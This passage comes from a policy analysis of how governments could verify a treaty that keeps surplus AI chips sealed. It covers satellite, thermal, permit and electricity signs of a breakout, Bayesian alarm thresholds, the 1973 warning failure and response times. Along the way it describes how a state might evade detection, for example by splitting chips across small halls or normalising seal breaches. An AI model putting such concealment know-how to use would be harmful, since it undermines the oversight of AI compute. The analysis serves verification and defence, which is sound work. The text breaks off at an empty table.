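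| Researchers leaving known jobs | Months or years before, if at all | Very for one person, less for a group |
| Builders and specialist contractors moving to a site | Several months before | Fairly, since permitted data centres need them too |
| Orders for chillers and coolant distribution units | Several months before | Very for chillers, fairly for the pumping units |
| Orders for transceivers and switches | Weeks to months before | Fairly, but much less if the parts are missing from the declared site |
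| Network technicians gathering at a hall | Days to weeks before | Little, if the hall has no declared chips |
| A report from someone who knows the plan | Any time | Little, if the source is genuine |

A report from an insider is the only sign that could be both early and clear, but no government can count on getting one. The report could also be false. A rival might plant a story to provoke an inspection, or a dismissed employee might invent one. If the insider named a building, inspectors could test the claim quickly, because a hall with 145 MW of cooling and no declared chips would be hard to explain.

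## New power lines, cooling plant and other signs visible at sites

A hall for 100,000 H100s has to get rid of about 145 MW of heat from its computing equipment, and the cooling machinery normally stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. New power lines and transformers are also easy to see. Satellite monitoring doesn't depend on informants or the state's consent, so it could give warning of a new hall even if the state had disguised its equipment orders and kept its builders quiet.

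### Recognising an AI data centre from above

Data halls look much like warehouses, with large, flat, pale roofs. Analysts distinguish them from warehouses by the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation around them. The table combines descriptions from Epoch AI and from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that also analyses images of nuclear sites.

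| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof | Lorries and loading bays along the edges usually mean a warehouse |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fan openings | Air-cooled condensers look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans, on the roof or beside the hall | Hospitals and offices use them too |
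| Backup generators | Rows of plain, container-like boxes without fans | They have no strong markings of their own |
| Substation | A grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | It may serve a neighbour, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |

An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise these features, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a chiller. A recent image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a researcher but very little for a government.

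Searching a whole country is much harder than watching a known site. According to the Federation's study, analysts probably could not reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings can be too generic. Epoch usually starts with a company announcement, a news report or another database. After its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to a known Amazon site in Indiana. A state preparing a breakout would offer no such hint and could avoid familiar designs. Intelligence services have better satellites and more analysts, but outsiders cannot say how much better they would do.

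Scher and Thiergart add that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI chips or ordinary servers. This matters less if an agreement lets inspectors visit any large undeclared data hall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using satellite and aerial images mainly alongside inspections of suspect sites.

### Construction stages

The Federation's study lists the stages of a new data centre in order:

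1. Site clearing
2. Laying out the hall
3. Foundations
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding
7. Ventilation, substations and cooling
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the building and start it up

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Monitoring the later stages requires sharper commercial images. Exposed foundations are worth photographing because their layout can show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

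At Google's data centre in Omaha, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building started operating in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a state built a data centre for its sealed chips at this ordinary pace, satellites could observe the work for more than two years before the state broke any seals.

A state in a hurry could skip most of the construction. xAI started from an existing factory in Memphis. Meta has put part of its Prometheus data centre in Ohio in weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The main outdoor signs are then the cooling and power equipment, and the warning time depends on how soon after it arrives someone photographs it.

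The table applies this to the worked example, in which a state spends 103 days converting a building and then breaks the seals. Here the cooling units appear on day 50, just after a satellite has passed, and analysts need a week to interpret the next image. These assumptions are illustrative.

| Sharp images taken | Analysts report on | Warning before 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Warning before 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
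| Every 7 days | Day 64 | 116 days | 58 days |
| Every 30 days | Day 87 | 93 days | 35 days |
| Every 90 days | Day 147 | 33 days | −25 days |

Monthly images would leave just enough time for the 30-day placeholder response before the lower target. A state could shorten this warning by installing the cooling last. If the cooling units appeared on day 80, monthly images would leave only five days before 10²⁴ FLOP. Public images are much less frequent than monthly. Epoch's page on the Omaha site lists five high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026, for a project that began four and a half years earlier. Clouds can also hide a site for weeks in rainy regions.

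### Ajman: checking what a builder claims

Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in October 2024. The Federation's study compared Khazna's announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed soil, which is consistent with that claim. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

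Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a state preparing a breakout would want to understate its own. Comparing claims with images would work in that case too. If a government told inspectors that a hall was a year from completion, an image showing rows of chillers already beside it would contradict the declaration.

### From cooling units to chips

Once analysts have found a hall, they need to know how many chips it could run, because that determines how long a training run would take. Epoch AI works out the number of chips from the cooling equipment in four steps.

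1. Identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure their fans and the floor space they take up.
2. Estimate the capacity of one unit, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power.
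4. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. This is the earlier power calculation for 100,000 H100s run backwards.

In symbols, the third step is:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. The building's permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Each tower therefore handles about 30 MW, and a hall for 100,000 H100s would need five to seven towers.

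The last step is the weakest for commercial sites because Epoch often doesn't know which chips are inside, so it assumes they are whatever the owner was buying about three months earlier. The type of chip matters a great deal, since 145 MW would run 100,000 H100s, or enough of the newer chips at Colossus 2 to equal about 170,000 H100s. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the register would list the types of chip in the sealed store, so the other side would have to guess much less.

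Epoch thinks its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a hall with 145 MW, this means an estimate between about 104 and 203 MW, or 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 days with the lower number of chips and 41 days with the higher. A government planning its response would have to assume 41 days, more than two weeks less than the 58 days in the worked example.

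The real error may be larger at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch adjusted its model using some of the figures it then checked the model against. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors than mismeasuring it. When Epoch's researchers applied the cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Epoch compares several kinds of evidence where it can. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

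Epoch AI's data center database held 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated the share at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. Even at the top of that range, more than a fifth of the world's capacity would be at sites the database doesn't include.

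That gap doesn't measure the share that could be hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, with a bias towards the United States, and as a small nonprofit can study only so many. The 45% is also weak evidence of how well Epoch would detect a hall that a government was trying to conceal, since the owners of most listed sites willingly announced them.

### Memphis, and whether images can show a site in use

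Images helped outsiders check whether xAI was keeping to a legal limit at its Memphis site. The local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

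The pictures of the 35 turbines came from a flight made to photograph the site. A satellite image could have given the same count, but apparently nobody had published such a count, although xAI's generators were already publicly controversial. The violation came to light only when someone compared the permits with the images, though both were available.

The study also used the site to test what can be learned from substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. A third, still unexplained, was about the same size as the larger one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. A May 2025 statement from the utility is consistent with that estimate. An observer could therefore use a large new substation to roughly estimate a hall's power before cooling units arrived.

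The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring operation. Little changes outside a finished data centre, and cars in the car park show only that staff are there. The images can't show whether the fans are turning or how fast, so they indicate a site's capacity but not how much power it is using.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing hardware behind AI, had been more sceptical. According to the study, they argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts can hardly extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The study accepts that no image shows the chips, but argues that images can still independently verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on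 Epoch's database, so this argument is partly a defence of their own project.

Both sides can be right about a sealed stockpile. Inspectors at the store would already know the number and type of the chips, so the other government would need satellites mainly to find out whether an undeclared hall existed and when it would be ready. Satellite images are best suited to questions of this kind. But if the hall already existed, the government would need to know whether anyone was using it, and Heim and Pilz's objection would apply in full.

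### Heat

Thermal images, which record heat instead of reflected sunlight, could fill part of that gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre would stand out because its chips and cooling run constantly, keeping it within a narrow temperature range all day.

In December 2025 SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released one of a large American cryptocurrency mine, which resembles a data centre in its power use and cooling. Heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were running and which were dormant. But the image was probably taken in 2023, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, because SatVu's only satellite failed in December of that year.

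Its replacement, HotSat-2, was launched in March 2026, more than two years after the failure, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. It began commercial service in July and can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, enough to tell neighbouring buildings apart. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that heat often reveals a data centre starting up days or weeks before any announcement. Its best published example, in *First light, real insight* (2026), is an image of a Cuban oil refinery taken on 25 April, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude.

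Heat would be the most useful sign for chips sealed in a working hall, because restarting them would involve no construction to detect. A sealed hall should be cold, so a warm one would be suspicious whatever its owner said. If 100,000 chips restarted just after one thermal image and the next was taken a week later, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still have about 51 of its 58 days left, but it would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. A state might also heat the hall throughout storage to hide a restart, which drafters could prevent by requiring sealed halls to stay cold.

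### Permits, grid requests and electricity records

Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit. The application gives at least the number of generators and their capacity, and often the address, the owner and the planned number of buildings. Owners have traditionally installed enough backup generators to power the whole site, which made these permits a good guide to how much power it needs. Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centres.

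Grid operators and utilities also publish some requests for power. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new large customers in 2024, many of them data centres. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI had asked for another 150 MW, expected that autumn, and was getting a substation to carry it. The announcement gave several months' notice that the site's grid power would double.

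These records would help China more than the United States, because Chinese analysts could read American permits online, while American analysts would find far fewer documents about a Chinese site. 404 Media notes that even in America, state and local rules vary and some construction information never becomes public. A government preparing a breakout on its own soil could also exempt the project from permits or classify the permits, so an agreement would need to require notice of large grid connections.

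Power lines are harder to hide than paperwork. Scher and colleagues point out that even free satellite images show the lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centres. A state could bury its lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

Electricity records could also help, because data centres use power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues think governments would share such data fairly readily, since it is less sensitive than most intelligence. But many innocent customers have the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, chemical plants and paper mills, along with 137 American cryptocurrency mines that together draw up to about 10,300 MW. Data centres account for up to 40% of Frankfurt's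 electricity demand, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits*, so one more steady load would hardly stand out there, although the strained grid might be unable to supply it.

A converted smelter would be the hardest site to spot. It already has the power lines and the steady load, and its meter readings might barely change if racks replaced the furnaces. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power from gas. The turbines would show up in images, but they need not stand next to the data hall. xAI put turbines for its second Memphis site across the state border in Mississippi.

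### What images would miss

A restart inside a hall that already has power and cooling would produce no new construction to photograph. The hall might be a declared data centre that the state had deliberately built too large. Analysts could compare its cooling capacity with the number of chips on the register, but Epoch's estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1.4. If a site with 250,000 declared chips had room for 350,000, an estimate that was too low by that factor would match the declaration and hide the spare room. Inspectors could measure the capacity directly, but they would have to do so at every large site.

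Some halls have no obvious external cooling. Epoch says that Amazon's standard buildings have no fans visible from above, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processor. It expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. But a state willing to spread its servers over a larger floor could keep using it. An underground hall would also be hidden from most cameras, though they might capture its excavation. Scher and Thiergart say that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction.

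The remaining limit is that visible signs fade as a site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, examined this effect, assuming about one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Could satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it |
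| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

At 10,000, cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building gives the site away. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The 10 MW threshold comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this analysis alone and that better methods might find smaller sites. Actual H100s need about two kilowatts each, including cooling, so 10 MW would correspond to roughly 5,000 of them.

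MIRI judges that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those near 10,000. For checking on another country, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful at both sizes. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, they rate satellites as somewhat useful and electricity monitoring as not useful.

Neither estimate was tested against a government trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They use production figures to set a rough ceiling. Epoch can name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far, and many of the rest are probably traceable, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. This ceiling would not apply to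 a secret hall built to receive chips from a sealed store, because those chips are on the register until the day they leave.

A state could also divide its stockpile among several halls that are each near the limit of detection. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents apiece would together have the same capacity as the single hall in the worked example. Slow links between them would make a large training run less efficient, but each site alone could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

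## Deciding whether the signs amount to an alarm

A permitted data centre needs chillers, transceivers, electricians and a large power connection, just as a secret one does. An analyst who finds all of these at one site still has to judge how likely it is that the owner plans to unseal its chips, and a government then has to decide whether that likelihood justifies acting. The alarm comes only after both judgements, and making them can take up much of the warning time.

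Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is a textbook on judging whether signs of an attack justify a warning. She first wrote it in the early 1970s as a classified handbook for American intelligence analysts. She calls a step that an adversary might take before an attack an indicator, and evidence that it is taking the step an indication. For a sealed chip stockpile, installing cooling equipment at an undeclared hall is an indicator, and a photograph of 70 chillers beside an empty warehouse would be an indication. Grabo treats warning as a belief about what the adversary will do next, which nobody can confirm until it is too late. She compares a list of indications to testimony in court, because a jury can hear a great deal of it and still not convict.

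### Weighing the signs with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change an estimate. It starts with the odds of a breakout attempt before anyone saw the sign, and multiplies them by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign in an attempt ÷ chance of the sign in a peaceful year)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a state will attempt a breakout this year, which is odds of 1 to 99. A bulk order for transceivers appears in 90% of attempts, but also in 30% of peaceful years, because ordinary data centres need them. Such an order is three times as likely in an attempt as in a peaceful year, so seeing one raises the odds to 3 to 99, a chance of about 3%.

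An order nearly always accompanies an attempt, but most orders would be false alarms. In 1,000 such years there would be 10 attempts, 9 of them with an order, and 990 years without an attempt, 297 of them with an order. Only 9 of the 306 orders, or about 3%, would accompany an attempt.

An unexplained seal breach is much stronger evidence. If it appears in 95% of attempts and 0.5% of peaceful years, the likelihood ratio is 190 and the chance of an attempt rises to about 66%. If analysts see both signs and treat them as independent, they can multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 570 to 99, or a chance of about 85%.

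The signs may well be correlated. An owner refitting a site might order thousands of transceivers and also hire contractors who break a seal while moving equipment. If 60% of the peaceful years with a breach also had a bulk order, then after a known breach the order would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the combined chance would be 74%.

Assuming the signs are independent could do more harm when one is missing. By the same arithmetic, a seal breach with no transceiver order would imply a chance of only 22%. That estimate would be badly wrong if the state had kept 350,000 spare transceivers from before the agreement and so didn't need to order any.

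The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody can measure because no sealed stockpile has ever existed.

| Chance before any sign | After a transceiver order | After a seal breach | After both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% | 36% |
| 1% | 3% | 66% | 85% |
| 5% | 14% | 91% | 97% |

Two governments could look at the same broken seal and reasonably disagree about what it meant. Something similar happened before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) recounts that American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, while France and Germany refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

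The 0.5% figure for peaceful breaches also depends on the number of seals. With one seal on each of 1,560 racks, 0.5% would mean fewer than one unexplained breach a year per 300,000 seals. If one seal in 10,000 broke each year without explanation, the store would have at least one such breach in 14% of peaceful years, and a breach would raise the chance of an attempt to only about 6%. Inspectors who found a broken seal would want to know at once how many others had broken, because a state removing all 100,000 chips would have to open every rack.

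### Where to set the alarm

A government that acts on weak signs gets more time but makes more false accusations. The table combines the invented rates above with the worked example, in which the state breaks the seals on day 103. The table assumes that the other side learns of the transceiver order on day 60 and of the breach on day 104.

| Trigger for the alarm | Attempts it catches | False alarms per 100 peaceful years | Warning before 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Warning before 10²⁴ FLOP |
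|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver order | 90% | 30 | 120 days | 62 days |
| Seal breach | 95% | 0.5 | 76 days | 18 days |
| Both, if independent | 86% | 0.15 | 76 days | 18 days |

Acting on orders alone would gain 44 days but lead to a false accusation every three or four years. Waiting for both signs looks like a poor choice, since it gives no more warning than the breach alone and misses one attempt in seven.

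How many false alarms a government should accept depends on what it does when the alarm sounds. If acting in time would prevent the whole loss, it should act whenever the chance of a real breakout is higher than:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breakout)

If missing a breakout were 50 times as bad as carrying out a needless inspection, the threshold for an inspection would be a breakout probability of about 2%, and a transceiver order would be enough to justify one. If a needless military strike were as bad as a missed breakout, the threshold for a strike would be 50%. The seal breach, at 85%, would exceed that threshold, but a strike on a nuclear-armed rival could easily do more harm than the breakout, in which case even 85% might be too low to justify one.

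A government would do better with several thresholds than with one. Grabo thinks officials are most open to early, uncertain warning when they can take a preliminary step without much risk or expense, such as a diplomatic approach, and much less receptive when they would have to move troops. Asking to see where 350,000 transceivers went is a low-risk, inexpensive preliminary step.

Waiting for better evidence also uses up time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst whose main problem is whether to alert her principal now or wait for another signal. The right choice depends on the consequences of both kinds of error and on how long a response takes. Earthquake alerts involve the same choice. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* explains that these alerts may have to go out before anyone knows how strong the quake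 will be.

A record of past alarms might not show whether the threshold was right. Grabo points out that when a warning leads to action that stops an attack, some people will say there was never a threat. If inspectors asked about a half-converted factory and the state quietly abandoned the work, the alarm would look false.

### October 1973

Israeli and American analysts saw Egypt and Syria's military preparations in 1973, but the attack on Israel on 6 October still surprised them. An American review that December called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", according to *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2012) by Matthew Penney, a historian at the CIA. A report dated 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, which would be in position by the end of the month. On 4 October American analysts still judged a major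 war unlikely.

Egypt had worked to make its preparations look ordinary. According to Copple, from the late 1960s it rehearsed an invasion each year near the Suez Canal, partly so that Israeli analysts would come to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the war, it called up four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise. It then announced that 20,000 reservists had gone home.

The analysts had some grounds for their reading. Penney notes that Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had repeatedly threatened war over two years, and that the manoeuvres looked like those of earlier years. Signs of war had also appeared in April 1973, when Israeli intelligence judged that no attack would come, and none did. But according to JNS's *Golda Meir the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness*, the two countries had intended to attack and Soviet pressure stopped them. If so, the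 April signs were a correct warning, and the analysts became more confident in their judgement because the attack was called off.

A state with a sealed stockpile could copy the Egyptian method, for example by ordering more transceivers than it needed every year, letting a few seals fail each winter and blaming the damp. In the Bayes example, raising the share of peaceful years with a breach from 0.5% to 20% would cut the probability of an attempt, given a breach, from 66% to under 5%. An agreement could guard against this by requiring a full count of the chips after every unexplained breach, however many harmless ones had come before.

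Israel also planned on 48 hours' warning, enough to call up its reserves. Copple describes a checklist, known as "the Concept", by which Israeli intelligence assumed Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Egypt planned a different kind of war, beginning with a ground attack across the canal. A monitoring body could make the same mistake by watching for one large hall while a state prepared ten small ones.

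On 5 October David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front, even though the head of Military Intelligence rated war extremely unlikely (INSS, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). By the next morning Israel's leaders expected war that day, and Prime Minister Golda Meir met her senior ministers and generals at 08:05. One of the two main questions was how many reserves to mobilise, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Meir and her defence minister rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first because they feared the diplomatic consequences. The attack began at 13:50, less than six hours after the meeting started.

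Israel's leaders had a partial success, because the army was on alert but its reserves were not in place. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that many warnings likewise fall between full success and complete failure.

In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to allow certainty, and that most major failures of warning come from leaders' psychology, because leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would fix this. Always assuming the worst creates other problems. In the chip example, it would mean treating every transceiver order as an attempt to run the stockpile again, when 97% of the orders are innocent.

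Copple recommends that governments base their plans on ambiguous warning. In an interview with the US Army War College, Copple advised treating unambiguous warning as "nice to have", since the final confirmation is normally the attack itself. By that standard, a treaty that relied on broken seals for its alarm would repeat Israel's assumption that it would get 48 hours' warning.

But it is risky to generalize from one case. Scholars study 1973 because the signs turned out to be real, and they give much less attention to the many troop exercises that did not lead to war. An analyst who predicted war at each exercise would have been wrong nearly every year.

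### How long a response takes

A more realistic response time than the 30-day placeholder has to include time to confirm the alarm, inspect the site, decide what to do, and do it. Existing treaties and past crises give a rough range for how long each step takes.

| Step | Fast precedent | Slow precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm: ask the owner for an explanation | 2 days, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 10 days, Chemical Weapons Convention |
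| Inspect the suspect site | About 9 days, Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 days just to get access, 2015 Iran nuclear deal |
| Decide | Under a day, Israel in October 1973 | 53 days, from North Korea's first cut seals to the IAEA's referral to the Security Council |
| Act | Hours to a day, military action prepared in advance | 30 days, return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 |
| Total | About two weeks | About four months |

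Adding up the fastest or slowest step from several regimes is crude, and some steps could overlap, since a government could draft sanctions while inspectors were still travelling. Still, the range is useful to compare with the worked example, where a two-week response would just fit into the 18 days between a detected seal breach and 10²⁴ FLOP. A four-month response would take longer than the 76 days left before the larger run, and would barely fit into the 120 days left after an alarm on day 60.

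The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for a challenge inspection, in which one state demands that inspectors visit a place in another. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival, and must then let them work for up to 84 hours. That adds up to eight and a half days. Members can stop an inspection only if three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

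These rules have had little use. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and the nuclear test-ban treaty, which would require inspectors to arrive within six days of a request, has never entered into force.

The Iran deal's procedure for inspecting undeclared sites would be too slow for chips. If Iran objected to a visit, it and the inspectors had 14 days to settle the matter, a joint commission had another seven, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Inspectors can often still find traces of enriched uranium after weeks. But in the same 24 days, a state with a data hall ready could install 100,000 chips in 19 days and run them for five, performing about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

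Another part of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed faster action. UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. A chip agreement could include a similar rule, under which a state that refused an inspection would face penalties unless others agreed to waive them.

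A government could respond to an alarm in many ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might disable a rival's dangerous AI project, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks on cooling or power plants and, if those failed, strikes on data centres. It argues that rivals should understand these steps in advance, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of a wider war. The paper is about deterrence without a treaty, but these steps would also help a government with little warning, because it could take some of the milder ones quickly. If the alarm were false, though, sabotage would be an attack on a country that had kept its promises.

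Officials also need evidence they can show to others. In September 1962 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo argues that even a correct estimate would have changed little, because President Kennedy could not have acted without hard evidence that the missiles were there or on their way. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* makes a similar observation about more recent cases. One reason it gives is that officials suffer far more for acting on a false warning than for waiting. An inspection helps with both problems because it gives officials evidence and does little harm if the alarm is false.

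### Aiming for two to three years

A much longer breakout time is one way to allow for slow governments. A proposal for an AI pause, posted online in September 2026 before Trump and Xi met that month, would require at least two to three years. Its method comes from the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

The proposal measures breakout time differently from the worked example. It measures how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best AI that the agreement permits to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. Starting up sealed chips would take up part of that time. The author thinks that, at the pace of September 2026, the world was only one to two years from such self-improvement. A longer breakout time would therefore mean going back to weaker AI, and the author's instinct is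 to destroy the parameters of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Limiting chips could also lengthen the breakout time. The author suggests that permitting a weaker model along with twice as many chips might leave it about the same.

The target of two to three years includes a safety margin because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

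The weak point is the one-year minimum, which the author calls "somewhat arbitrary". The argument for it is that institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings once a year. The Iranian case of 2006 supports it better, since the Security Council imposed sanctions 347 days after the seals came off. Governments that had rehearsed a two-week response would not need a year. On the other hand, a single year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would cut a three-year warning time to the one-year minimum.

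Such a target would require a sealed stockpile to hold far fewer chips. With 19 days for installation and no improvement in algorithms, a state would need a year or more to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if it had no more than about 17,000 H100-equivalents. For three years, the maximum would be about 5,400. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, no stockpile worth storing would meet the target, because even 1,000 chips would need only 12 days of computing.

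### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026), published by War on the Rocks, that better detection can make agreement harder. Monitoring access that reassures one side also shows it things it could exploit, so the other side restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access. Daley expects AI to speed up this cycle, since software that is better at finding violations is also better at inferring secrets from harmless data.

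His main example is the negotiation over a ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical study. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a full ban could also point out that a state might muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

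Daley's argument concerns agreements on running chips, where inspectors might see how heavily a laboratory uses its cluster, how the chips exchange data, and when it starts new experiments. Chips that are switched off reveal none of this. An inspector checking seals on crates learns the number, type, and location of the chips, which the register already lists. Replacing quarterly visits with electronic seals and cameras would shorten the detection delay from months to a day and show the other side little more than a dark warehouse. For this part of the system, better detection does not seem to require revealing more secrets.

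Monitoring would still expose some sensitive information. Daley lists how quickly a state can mobilise computing power among the things monitoring might give away, and a count of stored chips would partly reveal that. A rival that learned the store's location would also know where to aim an attack. If the sealed chips shared a building with running ones, measurements of the building's heat and power would cover both.

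The argument applies much more strongly outside the store. In the worked example, an alarm early enough to protect the 10²⁴ FLOP limit has to come from the preparations, so inspectors would have to enter halls where other chips are doing commercial or military work. Counting transceivers at every permitted data centre would show a rival how the inspected state builds its networks. A low alarm threshold would mean more of these visits, and a government might raise a weak alarm to get a look inside. The accused state would have a good reason to ask for a limit on inspections, as the Soviet Union did. Suppose it had 20 suspicious halls, one of which was a real breakout site. Inspecting three halls at random would find the site 15% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 35%.

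A sceptical senator could also ask how anyone knows that the sealed racks contain real chips, and inspectors might have to open some racks and switch on the chips to answer. Daley advises testing such doubts jointly before negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave. For sealed chips this would be fairly cheap. The two governments could seal a few hundred older chips, let expert teams try to remove or replace them unnoticed, and time a restart.

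## Warning time compared for stored and destroyed chips

Governments might need between two weeks and four months to respond to an alarm, and the AI pause proposal of September 2026 would give them a year or more. The table compares the warning they could expect under five ways of dealing with 100,000 surplus H100-equivalents. It assumes the state wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of Grok 4, and that the run takes 58 days once all the chips are working. In the last two rows, the chips are gone but the state still has a data hall ready to use.

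| What happens to the chips | Breakout time | First visible sign | Likely warning | Enough for a response of 30 / 90 / 365 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
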